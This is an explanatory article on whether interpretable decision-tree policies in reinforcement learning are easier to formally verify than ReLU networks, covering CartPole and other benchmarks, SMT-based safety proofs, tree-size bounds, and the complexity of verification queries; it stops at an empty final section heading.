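# Expressiveness versus verifiability in interpretable policies, and how close verifiable models come to deep networks

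## Policies, formal verification and the claimed trade-off

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The agent learns a policy, a rule that maps each state it observes to an action. The policy can be, for example, a deep neural network, which computes the action through layers of weighted sums, or a decision tree, which reaches it through a chain of yes-or-no tests. The choice matters most where a wrong action can wreck a machine or injure someone. A high average score is not enough there, and engineers would like a proof that certain failures never happen. According to a common view, such proofs are much easier to get for decision trees than for deep networks, but trees perform worse.

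### CartPole and the other benchmark tasks

Much of the research on verifiable policies uses CartPole, a simulated cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. The standard specification, the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, describes the state by the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At every step the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and earns a reward of 1. Each run, called an episode, starts with all four variables at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from upright, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed (200 in an older version).

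The return is the total reward of one episode, so in CartPole it is the number of steps before failure. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the agent's aim as finding a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over everything random, such as the start state.

Six other tasks recur in this research. The Farama Foundation specifies them in *Mountain Car*, *Acrobot*, *Lunar Lander*, *Pendulum*, *Pong* and *Half Cheetah*.

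- MountainCar: a car too weak to climb a hill directly must rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top. The state is its position and velocity, and each step costs 1 point.
- Acrobot: a chain of two links hangs from a fixed point, and the agent applies torque at the middle joint until the free end swings above a target height. It observes six numbers and has three actions.
- LunarLander: a spacecraft with three engines must settle on a landing pad. The state has eight variables, the agent fires one engine or none, and 200 points count as a solution.
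- Pendulum: the agent swings a rod upright and holds it there, choosing any torque between −2 and 2 instead of picking from a short list of actions.
- Pong: the Atari game of table tennis against a computer opponent, with scores from −21 to 21. The agent normally sees raw pixels, but work on trees usually replaces them with a symbolic state, a short list of quantities such as the positions and speeds of ball and paddle.
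- HalfCheetah: a two-dimensional running robot with 17 observed values and six joint torques, rewarded for moving forward over 1,000 steps.

### Two policies for the same task

A CartPole policy can be tiny. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that a decision tree with three nodes, one test and two leaves, earned the full return of 200 on a variant in which the cart also has to travel to the right. A tree of that size looks like this, with a test picked for illustration:

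```
pole's angular velocity > 0 ?
 ├─ yes: push right
 └─ no:  push left
```

The tree is axis-aligned, meaning every test compares one variable with one threshold. Each leaf therefore covers a box in the state space, and the action is the same throughout that box.

A ReLU network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the function max(0, x). Two neurons are enough for CartPole. Write x and v for the cart's position and velocity, θ for the pole's angle and ω for its angular velocity:

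```
u  = 2.18x + 7.22v + 20.64θ + 25.33ω + 1
h1 = max(0, u)
h2 = max(0, −u)
push right if h1 − h2 > 0, otherwise push left
```

The weights come from *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019), which trained a simpler model to copy a CartPole network with eight neurons. Since h1 − h2 always equals u, the network with these weights separates "left" from "right" with a single flat, slanted boundary that weighs all four variables together. A network with eight neurons and one output score has 49 adjustable numbers, and its boundary can bend wherever a neuron switches on or off.

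The tree and the network often choose the same action, but not always. Suppose the cart stands still at the centre while the pole leans 0.03 radians to the right and swings back at 0.04 radians per second. The tree then pushes left, while the network pushes right. We can't tell from either policy's return which of these choices, if any, leads to trouble later.

### Testing and proof

The usual way to judge a policy is to run it for some number of episodes and average the returns. That is testing, and it covers only the start states that happened to come up. A formal proof covers a whole set of states, including those nobody ever sampled. For safety in CartPole, König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, write the claim as

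∀ s₀ ∈ S₀, ∀ t ≤ n : s_t ∈ S_safe

The property holds if, from every start state s₀ in the start set S₀, the state s_t is safe at every step t up to the horizon n. The start set contains every state whose four variables each lie between −0.05 and 0.05. A state is safe if the pole is within 12 degrees and the cart is within 2.4 units.

König and colleagues selected six CartPole trees that each averaged at least 490 out of 500 over 30 episodes, then tried to prove them safe for 200 steps. No proof succeeded, and one tree could be verified for only 27 steps. A CartPole policy earns reward for exactly as long as it stays safe, but a high average return can still hide rare failures. One of the six trees failed within 200 steps from 12 of 100 million sampled start states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have roughly one chance in 8,000 of including such a state.

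The verifier tracks sets of states that are slightly larger than the true ones, so a "safe" verdict is always a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm. König and colleagues found concrete failing episodes for two of the six trees. Whether the other four are safe is still unknown.

### How a solver proves a property

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as the widely used Z3, is a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a given formula true, where the formula may contain arithmetic. A safety property is a claim about all states, so it holds exactly when no state violates it. The verifier therefore gives the solver the negation of the property. If the solver determines that no values satisfy the negation, the property is proved. If some values do, the solver returns them as a counterexample.

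Take this property: whenever the pole leans right by at least 0.1 radians and is falling further right at 0.1 radians per second or more, the agent pushes right. For the small tree above, a violation would need

θ ≥ 0.1 and ω ≥ 0.1 and ω ≤ 0

The last two conditions contradict each other. The formula is unsatisfiable, and one line of reasoning has settled infinitely many states.

For the two-neuron network, the last condition becomes h1 − h2 ≤ 0, and the conditions now have a solution. At x = 0, v = −1, θ = 0.1, ω = 0.1, the network gives u ≈ −1.6, so the agent pushes left and the property is false for this network. Checking one decision in isolation cannot show whether this is a fault. The push might be reasonable because the cart is already rolling left at that speed, and the agent may never reach this state.

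*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this kind of check step-wise, in contrast to multi-step verification, which also includes the environment's response. A multi-step formula has a separate copy of the state variables for each time step, and further constraints link each copy to the next through the policy and the physics. Bastani and colleagues did this for a CartPole tree over ten steps, using a linear approximation of the cart's motion. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to show that the negation had no solution. This is a proof, but only for a simplified cart over the first ten steps. All six of König and colleagues' trees also pass a ten-step check, including the two known to fail at later steps.

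Counterexamples are often as useful as proofs. Bastani and colleagues also built a toy version of Pong, in which the ball bounces off three walls and a paddle, and trained a 31-node tree that scored perfectly in 50 test games. But the solver Z3 found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle oscillates and can miss it. They added one node with a safer action for that region, then used Z3 to prove that the repaired tree never loses the game.

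Marzari and colleagues also cover probabilistic methods, which bound the chance of an unsafe action instead of ruling one out. These methods scale to larger networks but give weaker guarantees. For example, the tree that fails from 12 starts in 100 million would still satisfy a guarantee of "less than one failure in a million starts".

### Expressive, interpretable, verifiable

Discussions of trees and networks often conflate expressiveness, verifiability and interpretability. Expressiveness is a property of a policy class, which is the set of all policies of one form, such as all decision trees with at most 100 nodes. It describes which policies the class can represent, and at what size. Verifiability is how little effort it takes to prove that a policy has a stated property for every input in a given set. Interpretability is how easily a person can follow or reproduce what the policy does.

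The literature mixes interpretability with verifiability when it classifies policies. Saulières classifies the trees of Bastani and colleagues and the mixture of trees of Vasic and colleagues as interpretable policies. But Bastani and colleagues chose trees because their structure makes them easy to verify, and Vasic and colleagues write that they do not focus on interpretability.

A solver can verify policies that are too large for a person to understand. One of the trees that Bastani and colleagues trained for Pong had 7,967 nodes, too many for a person to read usefully. For a given game state, their method computed in 36 to 40 seconds exactly how far the inputs can shift before the tree's action might change. Vasic and colleagues suggest that a person can simulate a model by hand if it has few input variables and a depth of at most about ten. Even that limit looks generous, since a full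 tree of depth ten has 1,024 leaves.

A formula short enough for a person to read can still be hard for a solver to handle. One component of Vasic and colleagues' model is a compact expression containing exponential functions. Encoding it directly produced prohibitively complex formulas for Z3, because SMT solvers have no efficient procedure for nonlinear arithmetic. They avoided the problem with an algebraic simplification that leaves the chosen action unchanged.

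Expressiveness is also not simply the opposite of verifiability, because a decision tree with enough nodes can approximate very complicated policies. Bastani and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for using trees. Trees are inexpressive only relative to a limit on their size. Larger trees are also slower to verify. A 769-node Pong tree took under 3 seconds per state, while the tree ten times as large, with the same perfect score, took 36 to 40 seconds.

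### The trade-off and its premises

Vasic and colleagues state the trade-off openly when they describe the limits of their own model. It is more expressive than a single decision tree but less expressive than a deep network, and this limited expressiveness, they write, is "a price paid for easier verifiability". The remark sounds like one claim. It contains at least three, if the price is meant to be one that a user of the policy would notice:

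1. Easy checking requires a restricted policy class. An ordinary deep network would refute this if a solver could prove the same properties of it, over the same states and the same number of steps, about as cheaply as for a tree.
2. The restricted class cannot represent good policies at a manageable size. A small, easily checked policy with the same return as the best network would refute this for the task in question, no matter how anyone found it.
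3. The restriction costs reward. Measurements would refute this if the verifiable policies that people can actually train earned as much as the best networks on the tasks that matter.

The trade-off depends on three conditions. Restricted models must be easier to verify than ordinary networks, since otherwise there would be no reason to restrict the policy. Small trees must be unable to represent policies as good as any network's, since otherwise any remaining gap would come from the difficulty of finding such trees. The restriction must also lower the return, since otherwise the loss would be only theoretical.

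The premise about size fails for CartPole, where a tree with three nodes earns the full return. But this is weak evidence because CartPole is only one easy task, and even there return was a poor guide to safety. Results on harder tasks are more difficult to interpret. When a tree scores below a network, its class may contain no good small policy, or the training method may have missed one that exists. Bastani and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, building on earlier findings that deep networks do better because they are easier to train, not because they have greater representational power.

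## What a policy class can represent, and at what size

Expressiveness concerns whether a policy class can represent a given policy at all and, if it can, how large the model must be. Whether training finds that model is a separate question.

To make this exact, fix a policy class and a target policy π, and let ε be the share of states on which we tolerate a different action. Then define

size(π, ε) = the smallest size at which some policy in the class agrees with π on all but a share ε of the states

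where size means nodes for a tree and neurons for a network. The class can represent π, at least approximately, if this number is finite for every ε above zero. One class is more expressive than another, for a given π, if it gets by with a much smaller size.

de Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, use an exact version of these ideas for functions with yes-no inputs and a yes-no output. They call a class fully expressive if it contains every such function. A class A is at least as succinct as a class B if every model in B has an equivalent in A whose size is at most some fixed polynomial of the original size. Decision trees, voting ensembles of trees and networks of threshold units are all fully expressive in this sense, so they differ only in succinctness.

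### Trees of unlimited size

The same holds for continuous states, except that the tree approximates the policy instead of matching it exactly. We can scale each of the d state variables to run from 0 to 1 and cut the resulting cube into m^d equal cells, with one leaf for each. A leaf can be wrong only if the boundary between two actions passes through its cell. Scott and Nowak (2004), in *Minimax-Optimal Classification with Dyadic Decision Trees*, assume that the boundary crosses at most c·m^(d−1) cells for some constant c, which is true of any boundary with a bounded slope. The total volume of these cells is at most c·m^(d−1)/m^d = c/m, so the error goes to zero as the grid gets finer.

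The tree needs small cells only near the boundary. In two dimensions, *Classification Trees* (Nowak and Castro, 2004) starts from a grid of k² squares and merges those that the boundary misses. At most 8Ck leaves remain, where the constant C depends on the boundary. So a tree can approximate any policy whose boundaries are not fractal if it is large enough.

### A slanted boundary

The required tree size depends on the shape of the decision boundary. Suppose the state has two variables, x and y, and the target policy pushes right when x + y > 1 and left otherwise. An oblique decision tree, whose tests compare a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold, represents this policy exactly with one test and two leaves. An axis-aligned tree, which tests one variable at a time, can only approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase, and a closer approximation needs more tests.

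Cut the unit square into k vertical strips of width 1/k. Within a strip the boundary falls by 1/k, and the tree places its threshold on y halfway down that drop. The sloping boundary and the flat threshold enclose two small triangles in which the tree picks the wrong action. Both legs of each triangle have length 1/(2k), so

```
area of one triangle  = 1/2 · 1/(2k) · 1/(2k) = 1/(8k²)
error in one strip    = 2 · 1/(8k²)           = 1/(4k²)
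error in all k strips = k · 1/(4k²)           = 1/(4k)
```

Reaching an error of 1% takes 25 strips. Each strip has two leaves, so the tree has 50 leaves and 99 nodes, and halving the error doubles the number of leaves.

No axis-aligned tree with the same number of leaves does better. Let ℓ be the width of the piece of diagonal inside a leaf. The diagonal slopes at 45 degrees, so this piece cuts a square of side ℓ into two halves, and the whole square lies inside the leaf. The leaf has only one action, which is wrong on one of the halves, an area of ℓ²/2. The widths of all the pieces add up to 1, so with L leaves the total error is smallest when every width is 1/L, which gives L · 1/(2L²) = 1/(2L). The strips, with L = 2k, reach this value.

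With d variables, the construction cuts d − 1 of them into k intervals each and places one threshold on the last variable in each of the k^(d−1) columns. The error still shrinks like 1/k, so a tree with error ε needs on the order of (1/ε)^(d−1) boxes. For a flat boundary with equal weights on four variables, the error is at most 13/(32k), so 41³ = 68,921 columns are enough to keep the error below 1%. An oblique test for the same boundary needs only four weights and a threshold.

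A lower bound on tree size can also be derived from Scott and Nowak's paper, though not for this flat boundary. They stack cubes of side 1/m on one face of the unit cube in many patterns. The number of patterns that differ from each other in at least 1/(4m) of the volume is exponential in m^(d−1). They study trees that always split a box at its midpoint, and writing down such a tree takes a number of bits proportional to its number of leaves. There are therefore not enough trees with far fewer than m^(d−1) leaves to approximate every pattern. This bound applies to the worst pattern and is hardly specific to trees, because networks described by equally few bits could not approximate every pattern either.

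The argument with the squares extends to the flat boundary between the two classes. Inside any leaf that the boundary crosses, the cross-section is the base of two pyramids, one on each side. The leaf has only one action, and that action is wrong on at least one of the pyramids. If the cross-section has area A, each pyramid has a volume of at least a constant times A^(d/(d−1)). Adding these volumes over all the leaves again gives a minimum on the order of (1/ε)^(d−1) leaves, so the construction is the best possible up to a constant factor.

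In practice the exponent is often smaller than the number of state variables suggests. Scott and Nowak show that only variables relevant to the decision count towards d, and that when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the dimension of that surface replaces d. This matters for control because an agent usually visits only a thin part of its state space. The share of states is also only a proxy for return. For example, the three-node CartPole tree tests a single variable and loses no reward.

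### The gridworld experiment

Vasic and colleagues measured the effect on a small maze, an N × N grid with one exit on the left and one on the right. The agent starts at a random position and loses 0.1 points for every move. The optimal policy goes left in every cell below the diagonal and right in every cell above it. They trained axis-aligned trees and their own model, which combines several trees through linear splits, to copy this policy. In this maze, their model reduced to a single split with one action on each side. All the trained models matched the optimal policy exactly.

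| Grid size N | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned tree, nodes | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 21 |
| Axis-aligned tree, depth | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| One linear split, nodes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The tree grows roughly in proportion to N, as the two-dimensional calculation predicts. These are the sizes that training produced, not the smallest possible ones, which may explain the jump from 17 to 21. With only two variables, the trees stay small, and one with 21 nodes is easy to read and verify.

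Slanted boundaries arise whenever a policy compares two quantities. For example, the rule "move up if the ball is above the paddle" has a diagonal boundary in the plane of ball height and paddle height. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) plotted the decisions of a network trained on Pong and found both slanted and axis-parallel boundaries. To represent the slanted ones, they let their trees test the difference between two variables, such as the horizontal distance between two objects, as well as single variables. An ordinary axis-aligned tree can do the same if someone adds the differences to its inputs, so the size of a tree depends on the choice of variables as well as on the policy.

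*A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, which introduced an early algorithm for finding general oblique tests, reports that these tests often give much smaller trees than axis-parallel methods do. *Statistical Advantages of Oblique Randomized Decision Trees and Forests* (2024) proves a related theorem about learning a linear function that depends on every input. Axis-aligned Mondrian trees, which place their splits at random, converge on this function no faster than on the hardest function of bounded slope. Oblique versions can do better when their split directions suit the function. However, Mondrian trees ignore the data when they choose splits, so the theorem doesn't settle how well a tree fitted to a good teacher would perform.

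### Parity

A slanted boundary in a few variables makes a tree large, but a coarser approximation always needs a smaller tree. Approximation hardly reduces the tree's size for the parity function, which takes n inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd.

Flipping any one variable changes the parity, so a leaf can be right for every input that reaches it only if its path tests all n variables. An exact tree therefore needs 2^n leaves. If a path skips even one variable, its leaf is wrong on half the inputs that reach it. A tree with error ε can send at most a fraction 2ε of all inputs to such leaves. Each remaining input needs its own leaf, so the tree needs at least (1 − 2ε)·2^n leaves. With 20 variables, an exact tree needs 1,048,576 leaves, and one that errs on 10% of inputs still needs at least about 839,000.

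A network needs only the sum s of the inputs. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) spells out a version with n threshold units, where unit k outputs 1 if s is at least k and 0 otherwise. Adding the outputs with alternating signs gives 1 − 1 + 1 and so on, with s terms, which comes to 1 if s is odd and 0 if it is even. ReLU units can produce the same values with a zigzag:

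max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − … ± 2·max(0, s − n + 1)

*Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that one hidden layer of n units is enough. For n = 20, a network with 20 hidden units can therefore replace a decision tree with about a million leaves.

The tree is so large because its branches never merge. After ten inputs, all that matters is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, yet the tree has 1,024 separate branches and repeats the rest of the calculation in each. A binary decision diagram is like a tree except that its branches may rejoin. Kumano and Akutsu (2022), in *Comparison of the Representational Power of Random Forests, Binary Decision Diagrams*, point out that such a diagram represents parity with a number of nodes proportional to n.

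Oblique tests also remove the problem, because a tree that can test whether s ≥ k needs only n tests and n + 1 leaves. Combining many axis-aligned trees helps with some functions but not with parity. De Colnet and Marquis use the majority function, which is 1 when at least half of the inputs are 1, to show that random forests, which take a vote among many trees, can be exponentially smaller than single trees. A single tree must test about n/2 inputs on every path to be certain of the answer, so it has at least about 2^(n/2) leaves, while a forest with one tiny tree per input computes majority directly. For parity, de Colnet and Marquis show that even a weighted vote of axis-aligned trees needs exponential size.

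Majority is also a slanted boundary, but on yes-no inputs, and a controller might well count alarms or weigh several sensors in this way. Parity is more artificial, because nothing in CartPole, Pong or the other benchmark tasks suggests that a good policy would have to depend on whether a count is odd.

### Every ReLU network is an oblique tree

Like an oblique tree, a ReLU network divides the state space into regions with flat sides. For a given input, each neuron is on if its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. Each region contains the inputs that produce the same on-off pattern. Within a region, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so its outputs are linear functions of the input.

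A tree can therefore reproduce the network by testing whether each neuron is on, one at a time, layer by layer. For a neuron in the first layer, this is a linear test of the input. By the time the tree reaches a neuron in a deeper layer, the path has fixed the pattern of all earlier layers, so that neuron's weighted sum is also a linear function of the input. After the last neuron, the same is true of each action's score. To choose among K actions, the tree compares the scores in pairs, which takes K(K−1)/2 further tests. *Learning Prescriptive ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that a network with N neurons that picks one of K options is equivalent to an oblique tree of depth N + K(K−1)/2. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an algorithm that converts a trained network into an equivalent tree.

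For the two-neuron CartPole network of the previous section, the recipe gives a tree of depth 2 + 1 = 3 with up to eight leaves. But one neuron is on when u is positive and the other when u is negative, so most combinations never occur and the tree reduces to the single test u > 0.

Larger networks may not collapse like this. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M neurons can implicitly represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves. The network can be much smaller than the tree because all branches share the same weights, whereas a tree written out in full stores every test separately.

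The number of linear regions indicates how bad the growth can get:

- No network with n neurons has more than 2^n regions, as *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) notes, since there are only 2^n on-off patterns.
- With a single hidden layer, each neuron contributes one flat cut through the input space. For n neurons and n₀ inputs, classical geometry limits the regions to C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n neurons. The CartPole network with eight neurons and four inputs has at most 163 regions, not 256.
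- Depth allows far more. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) constructs networks with L layers of n neurons whose regions number at least on the order of (n/n₀)^((L−1)n₀) · n^(n₀). With four inputs and 64 neurons per layer, every additional layer multiplies this bound by 16⁴ = 65,536.

These are bounds on the maximum number of regions, and the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that the lower bounds come from carefully chosen weights. Typical networks have far fewer regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows that for randomly initialized networks with a single input, the average number of regions is proportional to the number of neurons. The number of regions also overstates the size of the tree a policy needs, because neighbouring regions often lead to the same action.

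Some functions do seem to require exponential size. *Lower Bounds for Linear Decision Lists* (2019) describes a function that small two-layer networks of majority units can compute but that requires exponential size as a linear decision list, which is an oblique tree in the shape of a single chain. For branching trees, the paper cites lower bounds by Uchizawa and Takimoto, which assume that the weights in the tests stay small. Like parity, these functions come from circuit theory, so we can't infer from them whether robot control policies also require exponential size.

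### Policies that suit trees

Any decision tree can be converted into a neural network whose size is proportional to the tree's. Kumano and Akutsu do this with three layers. The first evaluates the tree's individual tests, the second has one unit per leaf that switches on when all tests on its path hold, and the third adds up the leaf units for each action. ReLU units cannot jump from 0 to 1, but two of them can form a ramp, max(0, z/δ + 1) − max(0, z/δ), which rises from 0 to 1 over a distance δ. For any finite set of inputs, if δ is small enough, no input falls on the ramp and the network matches the tree exactly on that set.

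Trees have an advantage over smooth models when the right action changes abruptly. Suppose the right torque for a pendulum jumps from −2 to 2 at some angle. A tree can represent the jump with a single test on the angle, while a model whose output changes by at most R per radian must output intermediate torques over at least 4/R radians.

Rules over categories are an even better fit, and Scott and Nowak count the easy handling of categorical data among the practical attractions of trees. Consider a lift with three modes, a door sensor and a scale:

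```
mode = fire ?
 ├─ yes: go to the ground floor
 └─ no:  mode = maintenance ?
          ├─ yes: stay
          └─ no:  door open ?
                   ├─ yes: stay
                   └─ no:  load > 600 kg ?
                            ├─ yes: stay
                            └─ no:  go to the requested floor
```

A tree with nine nodes represents this policy exactly. A model built on weighted sums needs numbers instead of categories. Coding the modes as 1, 2 and 3 gives them an order and distances that mean nothing. If each mode gets its own 0-or-1 input, the weight on "fire" must outweigh every possible load. A ReLU network can still represent the rules at a size proportional to the tree's, so here the tree saves a constant factor and some awkward encoding, whereas for parity the network's saving is exponential.

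## Why one decision is easier to check in a tree than in a network

The simplest checks concern a single decision, without considering how the environment responds. One check is whether any state in a given region leads to a given action. Another is how far the state can move before the action changes. For a tree, either check takes one pass through the leaves. For ReLU networks, no known method is fast in every case, and probably none exists.

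### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

The region of interest is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable, and so is each leaf of an axis-aligned tree. To check whether any state in the region leads to a given action, a program compares the region with each leaf that has that action, one variable at a time. If a leaf's intervals overlap the region's in every variable, such a state exists. A tree with L leaves and d variables needs at most L·d of these comparisons.

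The second question calls for a measure of distance. Bastani and colleagues use the largest change in any one variable, so a shift of 0.05 may move every variable by up to 0.05 at once. For a state s and a leaf ℓ with a different action, define

ε(s, ℓ) = the smallest ε for which some state s′ passes every test on the path to ℓ and has |s′ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

The largest safe perturbation at s is the minimum of ε(s, ℓ) over all leaves with a different action. Bastani and colleagues compute each ε(s, ℓ) with a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear goal and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. If the leaf is a box with limits lᵢ and uᵢ, a formula gives the same number directly:

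ε(s, ℓ) = maxᵢ max(0, lᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − uᵢ)

Take a small CartPole tree with invented thresholds, where θ is the pole's angle and ω its angular velocity:

```
ω > 0.3 ?
 ├─ yes: push right                  (leaf A)
 └─ no:  θ > 0.05 ?
          ├─ yes: ω > −0.2 ?
          │        ├─ yes: push right  (leaf B)
          │        └─ no:  push left   (leaf C)
          └─ no:  push left            (leaf D)
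```

At θ = 0.02 and ω = −0.25, the state falls in leaf D, where the action is to push left. The action in leaves A and B is to push right. To reach A, ω would have to rise by 0.55. To reach B, θ would have to rise by 0.03 and ω by 0.05, and since both can change at once, the distance is the larger number, 0.05. The action in leaf C is also to push left, so reaching it wouldn't change the decision. The action therefore stays the same when θ and ω each shift by up to 0.05.

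The leaves of an oblique tree cover regions with slanted sides, so checking each leaf requires solving a linear program. The check still takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size.

But the tree may be huge. An exact tree for the parity of 20 inputs has about a million leaves, and a check may have to visit all of them. The equivalent network's output depends only on the sum of the inputs, so the same check can be done by trying the 21 possible sums. Checking a tree always takes little computation relative to the tree's size, but it can take more than checking a network for the same policy.

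### A case split for every ReLU unit

A solver cannot treat a ReLU unit as one linear equation. If z is the unit's weighted sum and y its output, then y = max(0, z) means

(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z < 0 and y = 0)

Once the solver has picked one side of the "or" for every unit, the remaining problem is linear, and a single linear program settles that case. A network with n units can have 2^n cases, and checking them all amounts to writing out the equivalent oblique tree. A tree has one case per leaf, and the leaves are already written out in the model, so there can't be more cases than nodes.

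Many units need no split, because their sign is the same throughout the region. The two-neuron CartPole network computes u = 2.18x + 7.22v + 20.64θ + 25.33ω + 1 and pushes right if u is positive. When the cart stands still at the centre and θ and ω both lie between 0.02 and 0.04, u lies between 1.92 and 2.84. One neuron is therefore on throughout this region, the other is off, and the network pushes right. Over the full set of start states, u ranges from −1.77 to 3.77, so the solver has to split.

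*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) built a verifier around this observation by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The search may temporarily violate the equation y = max(0, z) and repair it later, and it splits on a unit only after five repairs have failed. The program also keeps tightening the limits on each unit's sum. Once it had split on about 10% of the units, these limits often settled the rest.

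The test case was a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, with 45 networks of 300 ReLU units each. One property was that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks, with an average of about 1,240 splits and 11 minutes per network. In comparison, 300 units allow 2^300, or roughly 2 × 10^90, conceivable cases.

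The time a proof takes depends heavily on the size of the region, because a larger region leaves more units undecided. For one input to one of these networks, Katz and colleagues proved in 6 seconds that no shift of up to 0.01 changes the advice. For shifts of up to 0.1, the proof took about four hours.

### NP-completeness

Katz and colleagues also showed that no such technique is likely to work well on every network. They studied the general form of the first question above, which is whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for solving one NP-complete problem would yield one for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that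 no such method exists.

The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can evaluate this clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

The result is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network with one such unit for each of m clauses can add up the results, so its output is m exactly when all the clauses hold. A fast method for deciding whether any input produces the output m would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT.

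The proof works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network also accepts values in between. Katz and colleagues added units meant to rule out those values, but their condition also allows 0.5. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) fixes this gap and another in the proof, so the theorem still holds. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) presents it as a standard result.

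Sälzer and Lange also looked for restrictions that make the problem easy. It remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. But if the number of ReLU units is limited to a fixed value, the problem takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has, because the number of on-off patterns is also limited. The CartPole network with eight neurons has at most 256 patterns, so the NP-hardness result doesn't prevent it from being checked efficiently.

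A safety proof has to establish that no input violates the property. This can be harder to check than a violation, because a single counterexample refutes a property and anyone can check it by running the network once, but there may be no comparably short evidence that a property holds.

### Which questions are easy for which models

Verification and explanation involve more than these two questions, and trees do not have the advantage on all of them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three classes of models with yes-no inputs and a yes-no output. They are free binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches may rejoin and whose paths never test the same input twice; perceptrons, which compare one weighted sum with a threshold; and ReLU networks.

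| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the values of these inputs guarantee the output? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Can flipping at most k inputs change the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| With these inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Do some k or fewer inputs guarantee the output? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

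The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, as "yes" answers do in NP. #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to NP problems. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, since they would stay difficult even with a perfect solver for NP problems.

The first two rows are the yes-no versions of the region question and the distance question. Both are easy to answer for trees and perceptrons but hard for networks. To change a perceptron's decision, the best inputs to flip are those whose current values contribute most to it. The calculation is just as simple for continuous inputs. In the two-neuron CartPole network, u is 1 when all four variables are zero. Lowering every variable by ε lowers u by 55.37ε, so the action can first change at ε = 1/55.37, or about 0.018.

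Counting the inputs that a model classifies as "yes" is easier for a tree than even for a perceptron. If a path in the tree tests k of n binary features, its leaf covers 2^(n−k) of the possible inputs, and adding these numbers over the "yes" leaves gives the total. The same count is #P-complete for a perceptron, although Barceló and colleagues show that a good approximation is easy to compute. For networks, even approximating the count is intractable under standard assumptions.

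The last row is the exception for trees, because finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a single decision tree. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs are. In the CartPole tree above, the path to leaf D tests both ω and θ, but ω = −0.25 is a sufficient reason on its own because the tree then pushes left for every θ. A path can therefore include more inputs than are needed to guarantee the decision. Checking whether one set of inputs is sufficient is easy, but 20 inputs have about a million possible sets, and no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case.

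This exception matters little for safety, because proving that a region contains no bad action never requires finding a smallest reason. It matters for interpretability, where the goal is a short explanation. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that easier versions of the problem often suffice for that goal. For a single tree, a program can find a reason from which no input can be dropped in polynomial time, though a different, smaller reason may exist. If the reason may contain at most three of 20 inputs, a program can test all 1,350 candidates.

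A tree can also lose its advantage when the question covers only realistic inputs. Such a limit can be useful because a counterexample may be irrelevant if the agent never reaches that state. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) studied a classifier paired with a second model that recognises realistic inputs. They proved that the harder of the two models determines the complexity of the question. If the second model is a neural network, an easy question about a tree becomes NP-hard. If it is another tree, the question stays polynomial, because a program can go through all pairs of leaves. How easy a tree policy is to check therefore depends on how engineers describe the states they want to cover.

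### From one tree to many

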